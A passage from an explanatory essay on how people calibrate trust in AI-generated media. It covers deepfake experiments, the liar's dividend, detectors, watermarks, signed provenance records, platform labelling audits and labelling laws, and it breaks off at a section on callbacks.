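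Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not show how well people calibrate their trust. It would include those who paid but not those who hung up, so it couldn't distinguish a scam that fools half its targets from one that fools one in a thousand. It would also miss cases where people trusted too little, because nobody files a complaint with the FBI after ignoring a genuine plea for help. This was also the first year with a separate AI figure, so the report has no earlier figure to compare it with.

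Some people who pay for a fake may never complain. "Emily Hart" was an AI-generated social media personality created by a student with a Google Gemini account. He told Wired that he had made thousands of dollars a month from merchandise and softcore videos, according to Fast Company Middle East. We know more about where this fake came from than about the voice Deborah Del Mastro heard, because its creator admitted what he had done. But it is harder to say what his customers lost. Some may not have cared whether Emily existed, and those who still believed in her had no reason to report anything.

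### Believing fake scandals

WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that false stories about a political scandal were about as convincing in deepfake videos as in text headlines or audio. In the research, by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, the videos convinced more than 40% of a representative US sample that a made-up scandal had happened. They also made people think worse of the politician, about as much as other fake news did.

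*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found a larger difference between video and text than Barari and colleagues did. In Dan's experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the target's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Barari and colleagues had circulated their results by early 2021, so better deepfakes may explain some of the disagreement, but differences in the scandals and the people shown may matter just as much. According to Dan's title, journalists' fact checks can reduce the damage. If so, outside evidence can correct a false belief even when nothing in the video shows that it is fake.

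### Uncertainty after a deepfake

An early and influential experiment found that deepfakes caused more uncertainty than false belief. In 2020 Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, insulting Donald Trump with a crude word. Some participants saw a 4-second or 26-second extract, and others saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. When asked whether Obama had ever used the word about Trump, 16% of all participants said yes, 33% didn't know and 51% said no.

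People who watched the extracts were no more likely to be fooled than people who watched the full video, but more of them were unsure (35% and 37%, compared with 28%). People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that deepfakes can reduce this trust indirectly, by making people uncertain.

The loss of trust was tiny, however. The indirect effect was −0.015 on a four-point scale and the remaining direct effect was +0.005, so people who saw an extract ended up only about 0.01 points less trusting than those who saw the full video. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, so the difference could mean that the reveal raised trust slightly rather than that the deception lowered it.

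Uncertainty may also have been a reasonable answer, because the question asked whether Obama had *ever* used the word about Trump. Some participants may have reasoned that they couldn't know what he had said in private.

### Warnings that make people doubt real video

A warning about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos without helping them recognise fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this with two online experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a message above the clip warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

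Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the warning helped people tell the real video from the fake.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew his party. Among those who received a warning, 35% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24% of those who did not. The warning also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so some rejected a fact about him as well as the clip.

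These effects may be larger than those of an ordinary news story about deepfakes. Viewers may take a warning placed directly above a clip as a comment on that clip, and so have some reason to be suspicious. Romney's statement was also unusual for a Republican, which is partly why the researchers chose it. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually hear about deepfakes long before they watch any given video, and that the effect may fade, but they add that repeated news coverage could strengthen it.

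*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) found a similar effect with longer explanations in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. It tested videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling genuine news from false news. Participants were judging whether the news was true, not where it came from.

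More specific advice can avoid the problem. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about particular visual flaws improved people's detection of deepfake images without making them doubt authentic ones. The researchers note that earlier work with similar tips found more scepticism, but it paired images with news headlines, which bring in people's existing beliefs. They suggest that showing images alone and choosing flaws that strongly indicate a fake may both have helped.

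Signal detection theory offers a simple explanation for this contrast. A general warning that deepfakes exist gives viewers nothing to look for, so it can only make them readier to answer "fake". Advice to check whether the earrings match can improve their ability to tell real faces from fake ones, measured as d′, for as long as generators still produce mismatched earrings.

People may also become suspicious without being warned. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they think they are seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Amazon's bookshop mixes the two, and readers usually can't verify who wrote a book, so they may suspect any title. Lavan and colleagues found a similar effect with voices. Listeners accepted fewer real recordings as genuine after convincing clones replaced obvious fakes.

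### What people say they do when unsure

Many people say they answer "AI" when they can't decide whether an image is real, as we would expect if they had become sceptical of everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, gave 192 people a long test with equal numbers of real and AI images. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw scenes of war, disasters, politics, medicine, religion and work. Afterwards, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other group said they tended to choose "AI" when they couldn't decide. Li and colleagues call this a crisis of trust.

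The participants' actual answers suggest a lean toward "real" instead. Both groups correctly accepted about 80% of the real images, but the group shown everyday scenes caught only 58% of the AI images, and the group shown more sensitive images caught only 40%. They therefore answered "AI" about 39% and 30% of the time, although half of the images were AI-generated. The second group answered "AI" less often even though its members were more likely to say they leaned toward that answer.

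The test also included images that the researchers had degraded by sending them repeatedly through social media, or by printing or displaying them and then scanning or photographing the result. People felt much less certain about these images. If they leaned toward "AI" when unsure, they should have given that answer more often here. The table shows the share of "AI" answers, calculated from accuracy in the first round of the test.

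| Version of the image | Answers people felt somewhat or very certain about | "AI" answers, everyday scenes | "AI" answers, sensitive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 42% | 31% |
| Sent through social media | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Scanned or photographed again | 23% | 29% | 32% |

In the everyday group, "AI" answers became less common as certainty fell. In the other group, they became less common, then returned to about their starting level. A likely reason is that people call an image AI-generated when they find a flaw, and blurring or rephotographing an image hides flaws. People may also rarely feel completely undecided, in which case the question at the end applied to only a few of their answers.

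The 70% and 89% figures are therefore good evidence of how cautious people say they are, but they don't reliably show how people judge what they see or hear. Any survey of general scepticism has the same problem, because a person can say that she no longer believes anything online and still accept most of the pictures she sees.

### The cost of constant scepticism

Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, who studies online misinformation at the University of California, Davis, thinks that scepticism takes a lot of effort even when it works against fakes. In an article from UC Davis, she argues that believing what we see used to save mental effort. If people have to question every image, each of them has to work on a problem that platforms and governments are better placed to reduce. She compares AI-generated junk to pollution in a shared reservoir, where a few people can spoil the water for everyone.

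This is Shen's own argument, not a research finding. The article also describes two new studies she worked on, but neither measured the downsides of scepticism. One analysed more than 28,000 AI-generated images on Instagram and classified how they departed from reality, such as through impossible bodies or settings. The other developed a scale for measuring media literacy, because existing measures often rely on people to rate their own skills.

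A rough calculation supports her point about effort. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average. At that rate, someone who sees 200 images a day would spend about 24 minutes checking them. That person would still be wrong almost half the time if they did no better than Pavão's users.

Doubt can also lead people to choose their sources more carefully. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 readers, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short picture quizzes. One asked which image in each of three pairs was AI-generated, with "both" and "none" as possible answers. Readers got 28% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The other asked where pictures had been taken, and readers got 88% right.

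Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted every news outlet and platform in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Overall trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations according to Campante and colleagues' slides, and by 0.1 according to the abstract of their paper. Trust in the newspaper fell by only 0.02 points, on a scale where readers had rated it at about 2.9 and the social network X at about 0.2.

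Over the next three days, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper were 2.5% higher than those of readers who took the other quiz. The researchers estimated that after five months, about 3% of the subscribers in the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% in the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers compare sources. AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper loses less reliability than its rivals. It therefore becomes more valuable relative to them, even though readers trust it less than before. In Lee and See's terms, overall trust fell a little, but readers' behaviour reflected the differences between sources more closely.

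This is encouraging, but it may not apply far beyond these readers. Nearly all of them already paid for a newspaper that they trusted almost completely. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' habits did not change. Someone with no trusted newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news. Visiting a newspaper more often also doesn't prove that people judge particular claims better. A second survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no lasting difference in concern about misinformation.

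### The liar's dividend

Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This doesn't require anyone to make or see a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

Schiff and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on the idea. Participants read about, or in some experiments watched, a real incident in which a former US politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. They then read an invented response. Some responses said that nobody could know what was true any more, and others accused political opponents of a smear.

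After a written report, the politician won more support by claiming that nobody could know what was true, or by accusing his opponents, than by staying silent. In the earliest experiment, the share of people who opposed him fell from about 44% to about a third. After a video, claiming that nobody could know what was true did not raise his support. Accusing opponents made no clear difference in the first video experiment, in February 2021, but raised support when the researchers repeated the test in November 2022.

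The results for text may have less to do with AI than they seem to. When Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial, the claim did not win significantly more support. Politicians denied written reports long before anybody could blame a chatbot, so this part of the liar's dividend may be much older than AI-generated text.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was safe from false claims that it is fake. They noted that participants had been somewhat familiar with about half of the earlier videos, and that familiar information tends to seem truer. In early 2024 they showed German participants genuine footage of one of two little-known US state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then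 read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

Among the 182 people in the final sample, most of them students, the deepfake claim raised the average rating of one politician's leadership from 2.97 to 4.39 on a seven-point scale, and the other's from 3.01 to 4.07. It also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but it did not change their trust in the media in general.

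The choice of comparison probably explains much of this gap. Apologising meant admitting to being drunk, which was part of why the politician who apologised looked bad. Grohmann and colleagues didn't test a politician who stayed silent or one who simply said "I wasn't drunk". In their analysis, the belief that the video was a deepfake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). The experiment shows that lying can work better than confessing, even when there is video evidence, but not how much the existence of deepfakes adds to that advantage.

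Even so, a liar's dividend for video seems more likely now than when Schiff and colleagues found little sign of one, because convincing fakes still took some effort to make then. For one politician in Grohmann and colleagues' study, people who read the claim that the video was a deepfake were, on average, close to undecided about whether it was fake (4.12, where 4 meant "undecided"). That much doubt may be enough to help an accused politician. Repeating the experiment today, and comparing the deepfake claim with silence and with a plain denial, would show how much has changed.

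In documented cases, people have dismissed genuine recordings, but not always to a liar's benefit. The doubts about Benjamin Netanyahu's genuine briefing in March 2026, for example, supported a false rumour that he was dead. Ternovski and colleagues describe two older cases. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video he had shared himself, in which he conceded the election, was a deepfake. The same year, a woman in Pennsylvania suffered from a similar mistake when police accused her of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

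### Too much belief or too much doubt

The evidence suggests that people trust too much in some settings and too little in others. Victims of fraud relied on voices and profiles that deserved little trust, while viewers who had read a warning rejected real political videos. One possible reason is that wrongful doubt has very different consequences for the person in each setting. A mother who doubts her daughter's voice risks her daughter's life if she is wrong, whereas a viewer who doubts a politician's clip usually loses nothing she will notice, although the politician and other voters may lose something.

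If this is right, people may be responding to the stakes more than to how reliable the material is. A public campaign telling everyone to be more suspicious could then have the most effect where people risk little by doubting, and the least on a frightened person in the middle of a phone call. Nobody has yet tested the same warning in both situations.

The harm such a campaign does depends on the share of videos that are fake. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and that a warning increases "fake" judgments as much as it did in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, by about 11 percentage points for the deepfake and 10 for the genuine Romney clip. Viewers would then catch about 11 more fakes but mistake about 94 more genuine videos for fakes. If half of the videos were fake, they would catch about 56 more fakes and mistake about 52 more genuine videos for fakes. The warning helps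 viewers tell fake from genuine equally poorly in both cases, but in the second its benefit might outweigh its harm.

Trust in general did not collapse in any of these experiments, but most measured trust only minutes after a single video, warning or quiz. It could slowly fall much further over several years as people discover one fake after another. To detect that decline, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly with both genuine and fake material.

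## Detectors, watermarks, signed records and labels as replacements

A general warning that fakes exist makes people doubt genuine recordings too, because it doesn't identify which ones are fake. Software can sometimes supply that information. A detector estimates from an item's content whether AI made it. Other methods need the maker's cooperation. For example, a company can hide a watermark in everything its generator produces, or a camera can attach a signed record to each photograph. A social media platform may then show any of these results to users as a label.

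### Software detectors

To build a detector, developers collect many items whose origin they know and train a model to separate the AI-generated ones from the rest. The model learns to use whatever differs between the two sets, such as faint regularities in an image's noise or unusually predictable word choices. It then gives each new item a score. Someone chooses a threshold, which works like a human viewer's, and the software flags every item that scores above it.

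A score of 80% from one detector may not mean the same as 80% from another. A writer for Search Engine Journal (2026) ran one article, written without AI, through six detectors. One rated it 100% AI-generated, two others gave 78% and 42%, and a fourth classified it as human-written. The remaining two required payment to show a result. One article can't show how often these tools are wrong, but an editor who had seen only the first score might have accused the writer of using a chatbot.

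Error rates measured on many items are more useful, but how far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked items that are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real items. The table shows the results for 10,000 items.

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Flags that are right | Chance that an unflagged item is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
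| 1% | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 32% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 98% | 4.9% |

If one essay in a hundred at a university is AI-written, two out of three students this detector flags have done nothing wrong. Nearly all of its flags would be correct on a site where half the material is fake. A flag is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, and how much is needed depends on the setting.

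Few detectors keep the same error rates for long. A new generator might appear whose fakes the detector catches only half the time, while it still wrongly flags 2% of real items. If 10% of items are fake, 74% of the detector's flags are still right, so its users may not notice the change. But the chance that an unflagged item is fake has risen from 0.6% to 5.4%. The accounts clerk with the $10,000 payment should act only if the chance of a fake is below about 1%, and so can no longer rely on the absence of a flag.

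Hany Farid has said that deepfakes now evade some of his own tools, which suggests that detectors miss fakes in practice. False alarms are also a problem, as they were for some of the AI models that judged portraits. Compression and resizing can erase the faint patterns that a detector looks for.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a generator deliberately adds to its output so that software can detect it later. An image generator can change many pixels by amounts too small to see, following a pattern set by a secret key. Software that has the key then checks whether the pixels match the pattern more closely than they would by chance. Google's watermark, SynthID, uses the pixels of an image, the frames of a video or the waveform of a sound, according to AI Productivity's *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet*. Because this kind of signal can be spread across the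 whole item, enough of it may survive cropping, compression or a screenshot for software to detect it.

A text watermark has to go into the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and it can usually choose among several reasonable next tokens. In one well-known design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the generator slightly favours one half. Text written by a person who doesn't know the key will contain about 50% favoured tokens, while watermarked text might contain 70%.

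Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. In 200 tokens, a human writer would use about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. Watermarked text would contain about 140, or 70%, which a human writer would reach by chance less than once in ten million texts. In 20 tokens, 70% is only 14, and a human writer would reach that number about 6% of the time. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content therefore requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

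Editing weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens in their own words, the expected count falls to about 120, which an unaided writer would reach about three times in a thousand. That might justify asking a student a few questions, but a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would find about 30 that scored at least that high.

A text watermark can work by slightly favoring some words over others that would do equally well, which need not harm the writing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts rejected some users' worry that watermarks degrade AI writing. This kind of watermark can't work in a quotation or a sum, because there is only one correct continuation and so no choice of words.

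If software finds a watermark, a particular company's system very probably produced or altered the item, but the watermark doesn't necessarily show how much the system changed. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a stranger from a wedding photograph, the picture may carry a watermark even though the wedding took place.

People can also fake marks. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a warning from the bill's author that some marking methods can't yet withstand file compression, added noise or spoofing, in which someone imitates a mark. Spoofing could increase the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording could have an ally add a watermark to a copy, then point to the mark as proof that AI made the recording.

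Finding no watermark means much less than finding one, partly because each company's software generally looks only for that company's watermarks. In August 2026 the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies that make popular generators. Seven had no public detection tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the available tools recognised every test image from its own company's generator. The test conditions were close to ideal, because the testers knew which company's generator had made each image and could choose the right tool.

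Someone with a picture of unknown origin has to try one company's tool after another. Companies that sign the EU code must connect their detection systems by 2 February 2027. They could, for example, use a shared service or add a readable tag to the content that identifies which detector software should use.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record describes a file's history. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database. In outline, a record works as follows:

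1. When a camera takes a picture, or a program exports one, it writes down facts such as the device or software, the time, and whether AI generated or edited the content.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority states who holds that key.
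4. Anyone with checking software can recalculate the hash, test the signature and look up the certificate in a list of trusted ones. If an editing program later changes the picture, it can add a signed entry of its own.

This data is more accurately described as tamper-evident than tamperproof, the *Post* report's term. If a forger alters the picture or the record, the check fails. But he can delete the record, which leaves an ordinary file with no history.

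A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed statements about this exact file. Whether those statements are true depends on the camera or program that made them. A fraudster could display an AI portrait on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would correctly identify the image as a photograph taken by a camera, even though the person in it does not exist.

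Signed records can also expose deceptions that no AI detector would catch. For example, if a caption presents a ten-year-old photograph of a flooded street as recent, a signed date on the photograph would show that the caption is wrong.

The main weakness of signed records in ordinary use is that they get lost. Copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove its metadata (the descriptive data stored with the content), according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record. Watermarks survive such handling better but carry less information, so the EU code asks companies to use both watermarks and signed records for most images, audio and video.

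### What a missing mark means

Most files that people see have neither a watermark they can check nor a signed record. How much a missing mark lowers the chance that an item is AI-generated depends on coverage, the share of AI items that carry a mark. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are AI-generated, 60 of those carry a mark, and no real image does. The 940 unmarked images include 40 AI ones, so an unmarked image has a 4.3% chance of being AI-generated. The next table keeps the share of AI images at 10% and varies the coverage.

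| AI images that carry a mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 14% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A missing mark is weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated unless a very high share of AI images are marked. Even the 4.3% chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated may be falsely reassuring, because people who intend to deceive can choose tools that add no mark. Suppose that 20 of the 100 AI images are attempts at fraud, that none of those 20 are marked, and that the 60 marked images all come from honest users. The chance that an image is a fraud is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, before checking for marks, and 20 in 940, or 2.1%, if the image turns out to be unmarked. The missing mark lowers the chance that the image is AI-generated from 10% to 4.3%, but it does not lower the chance that the image is a fraud.

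Records attached to genuine photographs avoid this problem, because honest photographers have good reason to keep them. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs each photo when it takes it, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from a marketing company. But a missing camera record means little while most cameras don't add one. If 5% of the 900 real images had a camera record and no AI image did, an image without one would have a 10.5% chance of being AI-generated, barely above the original 10%. If 90% of the real images had one, the chance would be 53%. Missing camera records may therefore become suspicious over the next decade, but treating them as suspicious now would mean distrusting almost everybody's photographs.

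### How often platforms show a label

Hardly anyone inspects a file's metadata while scrolling through a feed, so a hidden mark usually informs people only if the platform displays it. The Verge reported that every clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora contained C2PA metadata, but that few platforms used it to flag deepfakes clearly. Suppose 10% of images are AI-generated, generators mark 60% of those, and a platform labels half of the marked ones. Then only 30% of AI images carry a label, and an unlabelled image has a 7.2% chance of being AI-generated.

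Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI-generated posts. For the test it reported in October 2025, it published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. In May 2024, TikTok announced that it was starting to label uploads automatically by reading Content Credentials (TikTok, 2024), but in the test it labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

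The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. If 10% of images were AI-generated and platforms labelled them at Instagram's rate, an unlabelled image would have an 8.7% chance of being AI-generated, so a user could learn almost nothing from a missing label.

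Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so the system can work when both the generator and the platform support it. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own website, meta.ai.

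These audits probably overstate how much AI content is marked overall, because they used tools from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and somebody planning a fraud would avoid those tools. The numbers are also at least nine months old, and new legal duties have taken effect since then. Repeating the same test would show whether the law has made a difference.

Some platforms are also trying methods that don't depend on marks. In November 2026, X was testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that AI may have generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). If the tags come from a detector's score, some will be wrong, and most could be wrong on subjects where AI posts are rare. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, that Instagram was instead stepping up enforcement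 of its rule that creators label AI images and videos themselves.

Advertisers' behaviour suggests that asking people to declare AI use does little without enforcement. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, checked Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in eleven, as containing AI media. Only two of those files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company used its own detector and has an interest in finding a lot of undisclosed AI. But if its software had the error rates of the detector in the first table, about 690 of the flags would be mistakes, and the disclosure rate among the other 2,690 files would still be below 0.1%.

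### What labels do to belief

An "AI-generated" label describes where an item came from, but people also treat it as information about whether the item is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labelling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with those images, and more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures.

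The last of these effects is the most worrying because those pictures were correctly left unlabelled. Even labelling every AI-generated picture would not prevent it, since a real photograph can illustrate a false claim.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on warnings about disputed content, which similarly found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. This "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy, so telling users that many AI images have no label may not be enough to stop them from trusting unlabelled images too much.

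Labels on text also reduce belief, though they may not change opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated a text about a public policy as less accurate when it had an AI label. They were also less interested in the policy, but the label had no clear effect on their support for it or on their concern about misinformation. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both made no clear difference.

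People value AI work less even when nobody is making a factual claim. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when told that AI had made them. It also cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which admitting to AI use made people less trusted, even by participants who already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

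Honest people have a reason not to disclose AI use. An advertiser who labels an AI image loses trust, but would probably keep it by saying nothing, since viewers seldom recognise good AI images. News organisations have a similar problem. In another study that *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, detailed notes on how a newsroom had used AI led readers to check sources more often, but also lowered their trust and subscriptions, although readers had said they preferred detail.

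A label's wording can direct some of this distrust toward misleading posts. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that say how something was made with labels that warn it could mislead. Both kinds made people less likely to believe misleading posts, according to *Unspectacular Feed*'s summary. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the posts, while labels that mentioned possible harm, with or without mentioning AI, discouraged sharing more strongly. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake should therefore say that it is misleading. But someone has to determine that first, and a watermark or provenance record can't show it on its own.

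Readers also responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher explained that it protected someone's privacy than when it said the image saved money, though in both cases they trusted the organisation less than when it used a photograph. A label can only affect people who notice and understand it. Freshfields reports that when the EU tested icons for its code, versions with a written word such as "modified" did significantly better on both counts.

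Most of this research can't show whether labels improve people's judgment overall. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that researchers usually put different labels on the same items, often all made by people. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out any real difference between AI and human material. To test whether labels help people trust what is reliable and doubt what isn't, an experiment would need to pair both true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images, and label the images as incompletely as real platforms do.

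### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide generators and organisations that use them. Providers must mark AI audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

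These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. That grace period has ended. A provider that still doesn't mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

EU labelling rules don't cover all AI-generated or modified content, although the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, wrote that all such content now requires a label. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* lists translations, source code and short outputs among the outputs that providers don't have to mark. The visible-label rule applies only to organisations and to people acting professionally. The Act's definition, quoted by IPTC (2026), excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who posts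 a deepfake as a private joke doesn't have to label it.

The European Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Signatories agree to sign and time-stamp their metadata, to use a second kind of mark where one isn't enough, and to offer a detection tool that is normally free. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, says that no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata. The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and IPTC says that no existing method meets all four requirements.

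Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". She argues that a company can fully comply with the marking rule while someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. This is a fair criticism of the marking rule on its own, but it may not hold for the law as a whole if platforms and messaging apps start reading the marks and showing people the results.

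#### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026, and an amendment, SB 1000, followed on 30 September. As far as technically feasible, providers must mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure of the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking it. The amendment removed an exemption for systems with no more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Unlike the EU's marking rule, the disclosure rule doesn't cover text.

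SB 1000 also dropped a requirement that providers offer users the option of a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, "regardless of whether either inference is warranted". The experiments on belief support both parts of this concern. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced another new measure, which prohibits deleting digital watermarks.

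From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users inspect a file's provenance information within the platform, and from 2028 it will require some cameras and other recording devices to add such information, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The camera rule may matter most in the long run, because it would give honest photographers evidence that forgers find hard to copy.

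Enforcement will be difficult when people run generators on their own computers. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the provider's system so that it breaks the rules, the provider must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. But the law doesn't require providers to look for such changes, and people who download a model anonymously are hard to identify.

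#### China

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible or audible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must also check uploads and word their labels according to the evidence. A platform must call a file AI-generated if the file has a hidden label, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says it is, and suspected AI content if it finds signs of AI itself. This gives viewers a better idea of how strong the evidence is than a single label would, provided they notice the difference in wording. According to Billo's guide, the Cyberspace Administration of China took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026.

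Laws of this kind are easier to enforce against companies and platforms than against criminals. The people who called Deborah Del Mastro could have used software that adds no watermark. Even if the voice had carried one, she heard it on an ordinary phone call, with no file to check and no platform to show her a label.

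## Checking the source instead of the content

Deborah Del Mastro learned that the kidnapping was a fraud when she finally rang her daughter. She had learned nothing new about the voice she had heard, but the man controlled only what she heard on his own line, not her daughter's phone. A second-channel check like this one uses a separate route to verify a message, so it works as well against a perfect clone as against a poor one.

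*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should treat any voice or video as possibly fake until somebody verifies it, much as some computer networks treat every login as hostile until proven safe. Taken literally, this would mean checking birthday messages and holiday photos. The stakes rule gives a more practical limit. Suppose the clerk with the $10,000 payment can ring the supplier on a number from an old invoice, and the call costs $5 of her time and always exposes a fake. Ringing is better than paying at once if more than one such message in 2,000 is fake (5/10,000), and better than ignoring the message if fewer than 95% are. Nearly all decisions about money fall within that range, but hardly any holiday photos do.

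### Callbacks, passwords and second approvals

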